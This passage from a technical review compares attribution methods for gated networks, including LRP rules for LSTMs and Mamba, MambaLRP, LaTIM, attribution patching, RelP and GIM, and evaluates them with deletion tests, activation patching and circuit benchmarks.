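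Signal-take-all gives gates no credit, yet it does well on sentiment, where words such as "not" change the meaning of other words. The heatmaps of Arras and colleagues suggest that negations get credit through the signal instead. They averaged signal-take-all scores over 213 two-word phrases like "not good", for which the LSTM predicted a negative sentiment. The negation had a mean score of 2.5 towards that prediction, and the positive word had −1.4. Every word in an LSTM feeds the signal as well as the gates, so a negation can get credit even if it also works by changing a gate. Signal-take-all would fail on a word that acted only through the gates.

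### The benchmark on Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP, which combines their frozen SiLU, their frozen state update and the half rule at the output gate. They fine-tuned Mamba language models of 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks:

- SST-2 consists of film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative.
- Medical BIOS consists of short biographies, which the model sorts by five medical occupations.
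- SNLI consists of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Emotion consists of tweets that each express one of six emotions.

They also used Vim-S, an image version of Mamba trained on ImageNet.

They first checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the output, for Mamba-130M on SST-2 and for Vim-S on ImageNet. Gradient × input violated conservation severely, while MambaLRP came close to satisfying it. They attribute the remaining gap to the biases, because LRP does not pass back the biases' share of the relevance. They give no summary number for the plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

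The deletion test used the difference between areas, with the predicted class's score before the softmax as the output. On images, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10 percent. The comparison included SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, and two methods that Ali and colleagues built on Mamba's implicit attention matrices. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across layers, and MambaAttr also uses gradients. A simpler version of LRP applied the basic rule for sums and froze the divisor in the normalization layers. These are the scores for the smallest language model and for Vim-S:

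| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.012 | 0.044 | 0.010 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | 0.200 | −0.039 | −0.787 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.377 | 1.661 | 0.486 | 1.808 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.857 | 1.296 | 0.453 | 1.808 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.657 | 2.228 | 0.242 | 0.389 | 2.427 |
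| MambaAttr | 1.190 | 3.126 | 0.513 | 2.003 | 2.676 |
| Simpler LRP | 0.877 | 2.217 | 0.673 | 3.079 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 3.906 | 0.989 | 3.523 | 4.715 |

And these are the scores for the largest language model:

| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 |
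| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 |
| Simpler LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in all 13 comparisons, including the four with the middle-sized model (1.4 billion parameters). Its narrowest lead is with that model on Emotion, where it scores 5.397 and the simpler LRP scores 5.199. On ImageNet, it scores 76 percent higher than the next-best method.

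Gradient × input scored below zero in nine of the twelve text comparisons, so its ranking was often worse than random. It did far better on the LSTM, probably because that network was shallow. A Mamba model stacks many blocks, each with a normalization layer, a selective state update and an output gate, and the errors from each block build up.

SmoothGrad is the best of the three gradient methods on SST-2 with the smallest model, but its score is negative on all eight tasks for the two larger models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same noise level throughout, which may have suited only the smallest model.

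Integrated gradients is always better than random, but it does worse than MambaAttr in 12 of the 13 comparisons. This result may understate how well the method can do, because the integral was an average over only 30 points. That was too few for some of Hao's networks and may be too few here.

No code was available for using the attention methods on language models, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own, which weakens the comparison with those methods. They had the original code for Vim-S, and MambaLRP's lead was large there too.

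MambaLRP is also fast. On one A100 graphics card, explaining Mamba-130M's prediction for a biography took 0.03 seconds with either MambaLRP or gradient × input, and almost a second with integrated gradients.

### Which of the repairs matter

Part of MambaLRP's improvement over gradient × input seems to come from its treatment of normalization layers rather than gates. The simpler LRP seems to differ from gradient × input only in how it treats these layers. If so, freezing the normalization divisor accounts for more than half of MambaLRP's lead in 12 of the 13 comparisons. On Emotion with the smallest model, it raises the score from −0.787 to 3.079, and the rules for SiLU, state update and output gate together add only 0.444. The exception is SST-2 with the smallest model, where the three rules add 1.101 and freezing the divisor adds 0.799.

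Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed the three rules one at a time, using Mamba-130M for SST-2 and Vim-S for ImageNet. In a separate comparison, they froze the output gate, which amounts to signal-take-all.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU not frozen | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No rule at the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate frozen instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
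| State update not frozen | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state rule matters most by far. Without it, the score falls by 71 percent on SST-2 and by 97 percent on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the extra term freezing removes from the state update makes the ranking worse overall.

The size of that fall is hard to interpret because the simpler LRP scores higher on the same two tasks (0.877 and 2.548) than the version with every rule except the state rule. If the simpler LRP uses plain gradients for the gates and the state update, the SiLU and gate rules make the ranking worse when the state update is not frozen. The rules would then work only as a set, and the ablation would not measure how much each one adds on its own.

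Freezing SiLU hardly helps, perhaps because its overcount is at most 28 percent for positive inputs. Applying no rule at the output gate lowers the SST-2 score by 13 percent, and freezing the gate is worse. The half rule probably helps because it restores the balance between routes that pass through the gate and routes that skip the block.

The tables give no error bars, so the small SiLU effect might not appear with different data. For the image model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used deletion scores to choose a variant of the rule for sums, which would favour their method slightly. The choice made little difference, since the eight combinations they tried scored between 4.196 and 4.715 and the best competing method scored 2.676.

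### Why the half rule fails on the LSTM and helps on Mamba

The half rule ranked an LSTM's words no better than chance, yet it beat the alternatives at Mamba's output gate. Neither paper explains this contrast. A likely explanation is that the two networks apply the rule a different number of times between a word and the output.

In the LSTM, the state at each step is the forget gate times the old state, plus new content. Arras and colleagues follow the relevance back through this sum with signal-take-all. Let $p$ be the content that a word writes $T$ steps before the end, and let $c$ be the relevance per unit of the final state. If later words affect the state only through the forget gates, the content's relevance is

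$$
R_{\text{signal-take-all}} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{T} f_k\Big)\,p\,c ,
$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_T$ are the forget gates the content passed on its way to the end. Each word therefore gets credit for what the final state still holds of its content.

The half rule halves the content's relevance again at each forget gate, as in the chain of gates described earlier:

$$
R_{\text{half}} = 2^{-T}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{T} f_k\Big)\,p\,c .
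$$

The factor $2^{-T}$ depends only on the word's position. Suppose "wonderful" is ten words before the end and supplies 1 unit of the final state, while the last word supplies 0.01. With $c=1$, signal-take-all scores them 1 and 0.01. The half rule scores them about 0.001 and 0.01, so the last word ranks higher. The input gate halves every word's score once more, which doesn't change the ranking. The relevance that the forget gates receive goes to whatever set them, including the later words, so it may favour those words further.

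This LSTM also reads the sentence backwards, and in that direction the same effect favours the first words. The half rule would therefore rank words mainly by how close they are to either end of the sentence. In film reviews, a word's position is only weakly related to sentiment, so one would expect a result close to chance.

MambaLRP freezes the forget factors, so the relevance of an old token shrinks only as much as its content did, with no extra halving. The half rule acts at the output gate, which multiplies the result after the layer has read its memory. Relevance therefore passes through that gate once per block, whether the content came from the previous token or from a thousand tokens earlier. A route through $n$ blocks picks up a factor of $2^{-n}$, which corrects the doubling that plain gradients would cause at each of the $n$ gates.

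The type of gate probably matters as well, since an even split suits Mamba's SiLU output gate better than an LSTM's sigmoid gates.

Two earlier results fit this explanation. On the addition task, halving at every forget gate predicted most of the half rule's failure. In the coin game, where the LSTM had no forget gates, the half rule gave the moneybag credit, while signal-take-all gave it none.

Two easy experiments would directly test whether distance is the problem. The first would use signal-take-all at the sentiment LSTM's forget gate and the half rule only at its input and output gates. The second would apply the half rule to every multiplication by $A_t$ in Mamba instead of freezing $A_t$. If distance is the problem, the first change should raise the LSTM result well above chance, and the second should hurt MambaLRP most on long texts.

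### Implicit attention and LaTIM

Wolf and colleagues used deletion tests to check whether it helps to include the whole Mamba block in the implicit attention matrix. They masked between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures and recorded the area under the curve of the model's accuracy, in percent. They compared the matrices of Ali and colleagues, which cover only the state update, with their own, using three ways of turning a matrix into a map:

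| Map | Matrix | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | State update only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention | Whole block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
| Attention rollout | State update only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Attention rollout | Whole block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| MambaAttr | State update only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
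| MambaAttr | Whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 |

Including the whole block improves every result, and most of the improvement is in the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The older maps apparently gave low scores to pixels that the model needed. Wolf and colleagues report better results for their maps than for similar maps of a transformer, but that comparison involves two different models, and one may be less affected by masked pixels.

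On text, the improvements were smaller. Wolf and colleagues used pretrained Mamba models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-E, a set of school science questions. When they added the highest-ranked words first, the area under the resulting curve rose from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939. When they removed the lowest-ranked words first, the error that this caused fell from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. (The caption of their table states the wrong direction for both measures, but the discussion in the text makes the right one clear.)

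In another test, on an RWKV model that classifies film reviews, including the output gate consistently improved the ranking. The method treats the gate as a fixed weight and gives it no credit, so the result shows that the gate's value helps to score the content, but not whether the gate should also receive a share of the credit. The only evidence on that question is the ablation that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran on Mamba, which favours giving the gate half.

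We cannot tell from Wolf and colleagues' ImageNet results whether their maps are better than MambaLRP's. Wolf and colleagues did not compare their maps with MambaLRP's, and they measured accuracy, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the class score.

Pitorro and Treviso did include MambaLRP when they evaluated LaTIM, but they used tasks with an expected answer instead of deletion. In the first task, small Mamba models of 13 million parameters learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens. When the model copies a token, the explanation should point to that token's place in the original string or to a neighbouring place. For the original Mamba design, the results were:

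| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision | Recall of the top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| MambaAttr | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| LaTIM, closeness to the output | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| LaTIM, effect on the predicted word | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The first column gives the probability that a method ranks a correct position above an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. MambaLRP scores below chance, although its recall is about the same as MambaAttr's. So it ranks about as many correct positions at the very top as MambaAttr does, but ranks many of the other correct positions very low.

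This is a poor result for the method that did best in every deletion test, but the two evaluations measure different things. MambaLRP explains the output of the whole model. Pitorro and Treviso took the maps for this task from the layer where the model had learned to copy, which suits methods that describe one layer. Their second task partly supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Mamba to translate German and French into English and checked whether the explanation linked each translated word to its source. With the original Mamba design, MambaLRP made fewer alignment errors than the whole-model version of LaTIM in all six comparisons. For the smaller model on German sentences with hand-made alignments, the error rate was 0.50 for MambaLRP and 0.68 for LaTIM.

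LaTIM did better than MambaLRP in the same comparison, with an error rate of 0.46, once Pitorro and Treviso took LaTIM's map from the best single layer. LaTIM is probably the better choice for seeing how tokens interact inside a layer, but MambaLRP has stronger evidence for finding the inputs that support a prediction.

### Two objections and a blind spot

A common objection to deletion tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Sentences with missing words may be ungrammatical, and photographs don't normally contain blacked-out patches. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the removed part mattered. In the arithmetic tests, zeroing an irrelevant number was enough to change the LSTM's output.

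Taking the difference between the areas under the curves for the two orders of removal cancels some of this error. Suppose that deleting $k$ inputs lowers the output by an extra amount $d_k$, whichever inputs they are. Both curves are then lower by $d_k$ at step $k$, so the difference between their areas stays the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose this score partly for that reason. Comparing each method with random removal, as in the LSTM test, has a similar effect.

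The cancellation fails when the damage depends on which inputs are missing. The tester removes a solid patch when a map highlights one object but scattered pixels when the map is noisy, and the scattered pixels may confuse the model in a different way. This could explain some of MambaLRP's large lead on ImageNet. The problem looks less serious on the LSTM, where Arras and colleagues got similar results from deleting words and from setting their vectors to zero, although the two alterations are quite different for a network that reads word by word.

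Another objection is that the test favours methods that resemble it. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the output, which is almost exactly what the test does. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore use occlusion as the upper reference point.

Their own results show how strong the effect can be. On misclassified sentences, occlusion has a result of 100 when it measures the change in probability and only 50 when it measures the change in the class score, although both versions remove the same words from the same sentences. The probability, like accuracy, also depends on the scores of the other four classes, so the probability version is closer to what the test measures. Signal-take-all explains the class score, and its result of 49 is almost the same as that of the class-score version of occlusion. Nearly all of its apparent shortfall may therefore come from explaining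 the class score instead of the probability.

The objection is weaker against comparisons between methods that are equally unlike the test. For example, signal-take-all and the half rule both make one backward pass through the same LSTM and differ only at the gates, and they score 97 and −3 respectively. The objection is also weaker against comparisons among the ablations of MambaLRP.

Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, so they can miss errors that matter for selective memories. In the earlier example, token 1 writes 1, token 2 erases nearly everything and token 3 writes 0.5. With frozen parameters, the scores are 0.02, 0 and 0.5. Occlusion gives 0.02, −0.98 and 0.5. Both methods rank token 3 first, token 1 second and token 2 last, so they get the same deletion score of 0.66, even though the frozen method attributes no effect to the erasing token.

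The omission affects the deletion score only if another token should rank between the eraser and the rest. If a fourth token writes −0.1, the frozen method ranks that token below the eraser and scores 0.70, compared with 0.90 for occlusion, which is still most of the available score. MambaLRP's success in the benchmark therefore does not show that it gives credit to tokens that control the memory. The benchmark's tasks may also contain few such tokens, since a model processing reviews, tweets or short biographies has little need to discard earlier text.

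## Tests against interventions inside language models

Deletion tests change a model's input. Researchers can also overwrite one of its internal activations during a run and record how the output changes. This measures a component's effect directly, and they can compare the result with the score a gradient method gives that component.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The usual task is indirect object identification, which *MIB* (2025) illustrates with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The second prompt, called the patch prompt, swaps the two roles so the right answer is "John".

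The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs the original prompt again while overwriting one component's activation with its value from the patch prompt. The component can be an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), the output of an MLP block or a single neuron. Write $n(x)$ for its activation on the original prompt $x$ and $n(x')$ for its activation on the patch prompt. $L$ is a score computed from the output, usually the difference between the model's scores for the two names before the softmax. The effect of the component is

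$$
c(n) = L\big(x \text{ with } n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x),
$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. Each component needs its own run, which is too expensive for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$
\hat c(n) = \big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\Big|_{x} .
$$

This is gradient × input for an internal component, apart from the sign, with the patch prompt in place of a zero baseline.

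### How a gated MLP can spoil the estimate

Attribution patching is exact if the output depends linearly on the component. A gated MLP breaks this condition because both of its projections take their input from the residual stream, the running sum to which every earlier component adds its output. Patching an earlier component can therefore change both the gate and the signal it multiplies.

Suppose a quantity $x$ feeds both branches unchanged and the SiLU gate is wide open, so that the unit computes roughly $x^2$. If $x$ is 3 on the original prompt, the effect of patching it and the two estimates are:

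| Value on the patch prompt | Measured change | Attribution patching | With the half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| 1 | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| 2 | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The half rule is exact when the patch sets $x$ to zero, the case its derivation assumed. For a small change, the plain gradient is nearly right, and halving it makes the estimate about half as large as it should be. The half rule is better only if the patched value is closer to zero than to the original value. Many components contribute to the residual stream, so patching one may change the total only slightly, which favours the plain gradient. The half rule is therefore harder to justify for patching than for explaining a whole output.

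A closed gate causes a different error. Suppose patching a component moves the gate's pre-activation from −8 to 2 while the signal stays at 3. The unit's output rises by 5.29, but attribution patching estimates a change of −0.07, because SiLU is almost flat at −8 and slopes slightly downward. Freezing the sigmoid and applying the half rule gives 0.005, which is no better, because both repairs use the gate's value on the original prompt. Integrated gradients between the two activations gives the full 5.29.

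### Relevance Patching

Relevance Patching, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like MambaLRP, it freezes the normalization divisors and the inner gate in each GELU or SiLU, and applies the half rule in gated MLPs. The experiment uses no special rule for attention. RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

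They tested it on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For each model, they computed the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by activation patching, where 1 means perfect linear agreement:

| Model | Gated MLPs | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | no | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
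| GPT-2 Medium | no | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | no | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP also did better on attention outputs in every model except GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already at 0.979.

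The paper's headline result is an increase from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, and Jafari and colleagues did not apply the half rule to it, so the gain must come from freezing the normalization divisor, freezing the inner gate of GELU, or both.

Results for the three models with gated MLPs are mixed. If gated products were the main source of error, attribution patching should be less accurate in these models than in the other five, and RelP should improve it more. The residual stream fits this pattern: attribution patching averaged 0.44 in the gated models and 0.72 in the others, and RelP gained 0.31 and 0.18 respectively. MLP outputs show the reverse, with attribution patching averaging 0.70 in the gated models and 0.35 in the others, and RelP gaining 0.15 and 0.62. Gating could explain the residual-stream result, because the residual stream feeds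 both branches of every later gated MLP. But the two groups also differ in size and in their normalization layers, and Jafari and colleagues never removed the half rule on its own to measure its effect.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so the half rule can help here only by correcting the relative weights of routes that pass through different numbers of gates.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs, using a method that does not depend on single-component effects. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The test left the highest-scoring neurons unchanged, a subset called a circuit, and set all the others to their average values. A circuit of about 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference.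 Integrated gradients needed more neurons, even though it used ten backward passes instead of one.

The same paper also gives an example about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, and 23 of these with clear descriptions fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. These are good results for RelP as a whole on a gated model, but RelP also froze the attention weights, and the main comparisons again include no version without the half rule.

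### Is gating a large source of error?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of attribution patching's errors. They took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of the measured effects. These are the errors on the indirect-object task, in percent:

| Model | Gated MLPs | Attribution patching | With a curvature correction | Integrated gradients |
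|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 22.3 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | yes | 14.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 19.8 | 8.4 | too expensive |

Attribution patching is no worse in the gated models than in the others. On factual recall, its error was 42 to 61 percent in four gated models and 69 percent in Pythia-410M, which has no gates. The gates may still contribute to the error.

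The curvature correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, the corrected estimate is

$$
\hat c(n) + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .
$$

This correction is exact for a product of two linear branches. In the $x^2$ example, the added term is 9 when the patch value is 0, which changes the estimate from −18 to −9. When the patch value is 2, the estimate changes from −6 to −5. The method therefore corrects a gated product without a fixed factor of one half, but it requires one more backward pass for each component. The correction can overshoot if the patch is large, as it did on Pythia-410M. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18.0 percent on that model and to 3.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

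Zhang and Wang also examined where the error arises. In the models where they compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the activation function at the patched neuron, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 percent. So a neuron on a strongly curved part of its activation function does not necessarily have a bad estimate. The response of the rest of the network, including any later gates, matters more.

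### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues combined three changes to the backward pass in a method they call Gradient Interaction Modifications, or GIM:

- It halves the gradient at products, as described earlier, twice in each attention layer and once in each gated MLP.
- It freezes the divisor in normalization layers.
- It recomputes the softmax of each attention layer with a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more even, and uses the result only for gradients.

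The third change addresses a failure related to gate saturation. Suppose two earlier tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the same value. Lowering the attention score of one token shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. If $a_j$ is the score before the softmax, $s_j$ the weight after it, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output $z$ for that weight, then

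$$
\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).
$$

When all the tokens with noticeable weight make the same contribution, the differences $g_j-g_k$ vanish and the gradient vanishes with them, even if the output depends on those tokens jointly. The cause is compensation by other tokens, unlike at a saturated gate. The higher temperature gives more weight to tokens with different contributions, so they count in the sum again. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

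### GIM on the benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods by the circuits they select. The components here are edges, connections between one part of the model and a later one. A method ranks the edges, and the test keeps the top fraction $k$ and gives the others their values from the counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong answer, the share of performance that the circuit $C_k$ recovers is

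$$
f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\text{no edges})}{m(\text{all edges})-m(\text{no edges})}.
$$

The circuit performance ratio is the area under $f$ as $k$ goes from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Edin and colleagues report it for 11 pairs of model and task. The table gives the average and five of the pairs:

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Gemma-2, names | Llama-3.1, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
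|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| Activation patching of edges | not run | 2.30 | 1.21 | not run | not run | 0.85 |

GIM has the best score on 10 of the 11 pairs. However, a score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can raise its score by leaving out edges that work against the right answer, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the circuit reproduces the model better.

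The benchmark's second measure, the area between $f$ and 1, penalizes a circuit when $f$ exceeds 1. Lower is better, and GIM and attribution patching with integrated gradients both average 0.07, while plain attribution patching averages 0.08. The measure ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, and Edin and colleagues fairly object that it penalizes methods for finding edges with negative effects. Still, GIM's lead depends on the measure, and it seems to come mostly from telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

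### What dividing at products contributes

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens for seven language models, all with gated MLPs, on six datasets. They replaced tokens with a space in order of score. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in output when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first, and sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced first. GIM clearly beat gradient × input and usually beat integrated gradients. With Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, for example, comprehensiveness was 0.39 for gradient × input, 0.40 for integrated gradients and 0.60 for GIM.

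AttnLRP, which also halves relevance at products, scored 0.61 there. On the 30 pairs where both methods ran, GIM had higher comprehensiveness on 17 and AttnLRP on nine, with four ties after rounding. The two methods performed similarly, and both did far better than the plain gradient.

The most useful experiment for the question of gating is the ablation, in which Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn and also added each one alone to the plain gradient. They did this for five models on the six datasets. Averaging their 30 published scores for each version gives:

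| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Only halving at products | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Only frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Only the softmax change | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| GIM without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |

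Of GIM's changes to the gradient, halving it at products matters most. Without the halving, comprehensiveness falls in all 30 cases, and GIM does no better on average than the plain gradient. Freezing normalization matters second most. The softmax change adds little, although self-repair is the paper's main theme.

The effects of the changes also depend on each other. Halving alone raises comprehensiveness by 0.11 and freezing alone by 0.01, but together they raise it by 0.28 (last row of the table). The arithmetic of degrees in an earlier section suggests why. A product inflates scores and a normalization layer cancels them, so correcting only one error leaves the other in place and may remove what was partly offsetting it.

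This is the best evidence that the half rule helps in modern language models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of applying the rule at the gated MLP. Edin and colleagues always switched the halving on or off at all three kinds of product together, and two of the three are in attention. A large gain doesn't require a gated MLP, since GIM raised the circuit score of GPT-2, which has none, from 1.20 to 2.24. On the same task, the gains were larger in the three gated models, where the score rose to between 2.7 and 7.8 times its plain value. This is consistent with the gates contributing, though the models differ in many other ways. Another ablation with the halving only at the gated MLP would test this directly and would take little compute.

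Edin and colleagues call the halving an oversimplification. It assumes that both factors depend fully on whatever is perturbed. An individual attention head may affect the gate but hardly affect the signal. Its effect on the product is then nearly linear, so halving the gradient makes the estimate half as large as it should be.

### Gradient scores and measured effects in Mamba

Researchers disagree about whether gradients are reliable inside gated models. One reported that gradient scores, especially those from integrated gradients, are almost identical to the effects of ablating each component, in both Mamba and transformers. The evidence cited for Mamba is *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

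They studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which answered about 96 percent of their three-name prompts correctly. They scored every connection between layers using attribution patching with integrated gradients, then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that still gave 85 percent accuracy. They pruned that set with ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and drops those with little effect. The final circuit answered 88 percent of held-out prompts correctly. Its normalized score difference was 0.84, where 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches a model given the altered prompt.

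The paper shows the gradient scores and the measured effects side by side as coloured grids but gives no correlation, so "almost identical" is a judgement by eye. The measured effects also come from the ACDC run, which covered only connections that the gradient scores had already selected. The grids can therefore show that a high score was correct, but not whether any important connections scored near zero, which is the typical error with a saturated gate.

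Some of the other results support the gradient scores. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39 stood out in the gradient scores, and also when they zeroed whole layers and when they patched layer inputs. The gradient method gave very low scores to the connections that leave layer 39 before the last token. Removing all of them lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

The agreement is good here, although gradient × input often ranked the words in Mamba's input worse than chance in the deletion tests. The two tests differ in how far the gradient has to extrapolate. Here the prompts differ only in a name, so the distance is short, and integrated gradients covers it in several steps. In the deletion tests, gradient × input extrapolated from the full input to zero.

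Like the passkey test, the task barely tests the gates. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average representation of one name in layer 39 and added that of another, which made the model favour the substituted name in more than 95 percent of cases. The memory in that layer seems to carry names as content from the start of the prompt to the end. The gradient scores covered whole layers, not the forget, write and read factors inside them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried to visualize how the step size adds information to the memory or removes it, but did not find the result very insightful. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about tokens that matter because they erase something.

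### When components compensate for one another

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as the correct score. Activation patching is correct by definition if the score is meant to measure the effect of changing a single component and nothing else. But researchers usually want to know which components produce a behaviour, and patching one component at a time can mislead them. If two attention heads can each supply the right name, activation patching gives both a score of zero, just as occlusion did with the redundant a's in Hao's string aacb. An attribution method that agreed perfectly with activation patching would also score both heads at zero.

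In the benchmark, exact single-edge effects were a poor guide to which edges to keep together on at least one model, Qwen-2.5. Activation patching of edges measures each edge's effect exactly, but its circuits scored 1.21 on names and 0.85 on multiple choice, compared with 2.02 and 2.47 for GIM. It also did far worse on the measure that penalizes overshooting, where lower is better (0.49 against 0.02 on names). The two methods were about equal on GPT-2.

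Zhang and Wang found that GIM matched activation patching of single components significantly less well than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task, GIM's error was 55 percent for GPT-2 and 26 percent for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 18 and 17 percent for plain attribution patching. Scale may explain part of the gap, because halving gradients shrinks the scores and this error measure, unlike a correlation, penalizes that. But scale cannot explain all of it, since GIM was still worse at identifying the most important heads on the one task where it had the smaller error. They conclude that accuracy for single components and faithfulness of circuits are different goals.

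RelP's high correlations with activation patching therefore show that it predicts single effects well, not that its scores describe how components work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) raises a similar objection to activation patching itself. Researchers build circuits from effects measured at single sites, then reuse those measurements to describe the rest of the circuit, which single-site patching cannot generally justify.

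Testing whole circuits avoids this problem but doesn't give a single answer either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits with RelP and with attribution patching using integrated gradients, across five models with gated MLPs and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. The two methods' component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23 percent of the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in either. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

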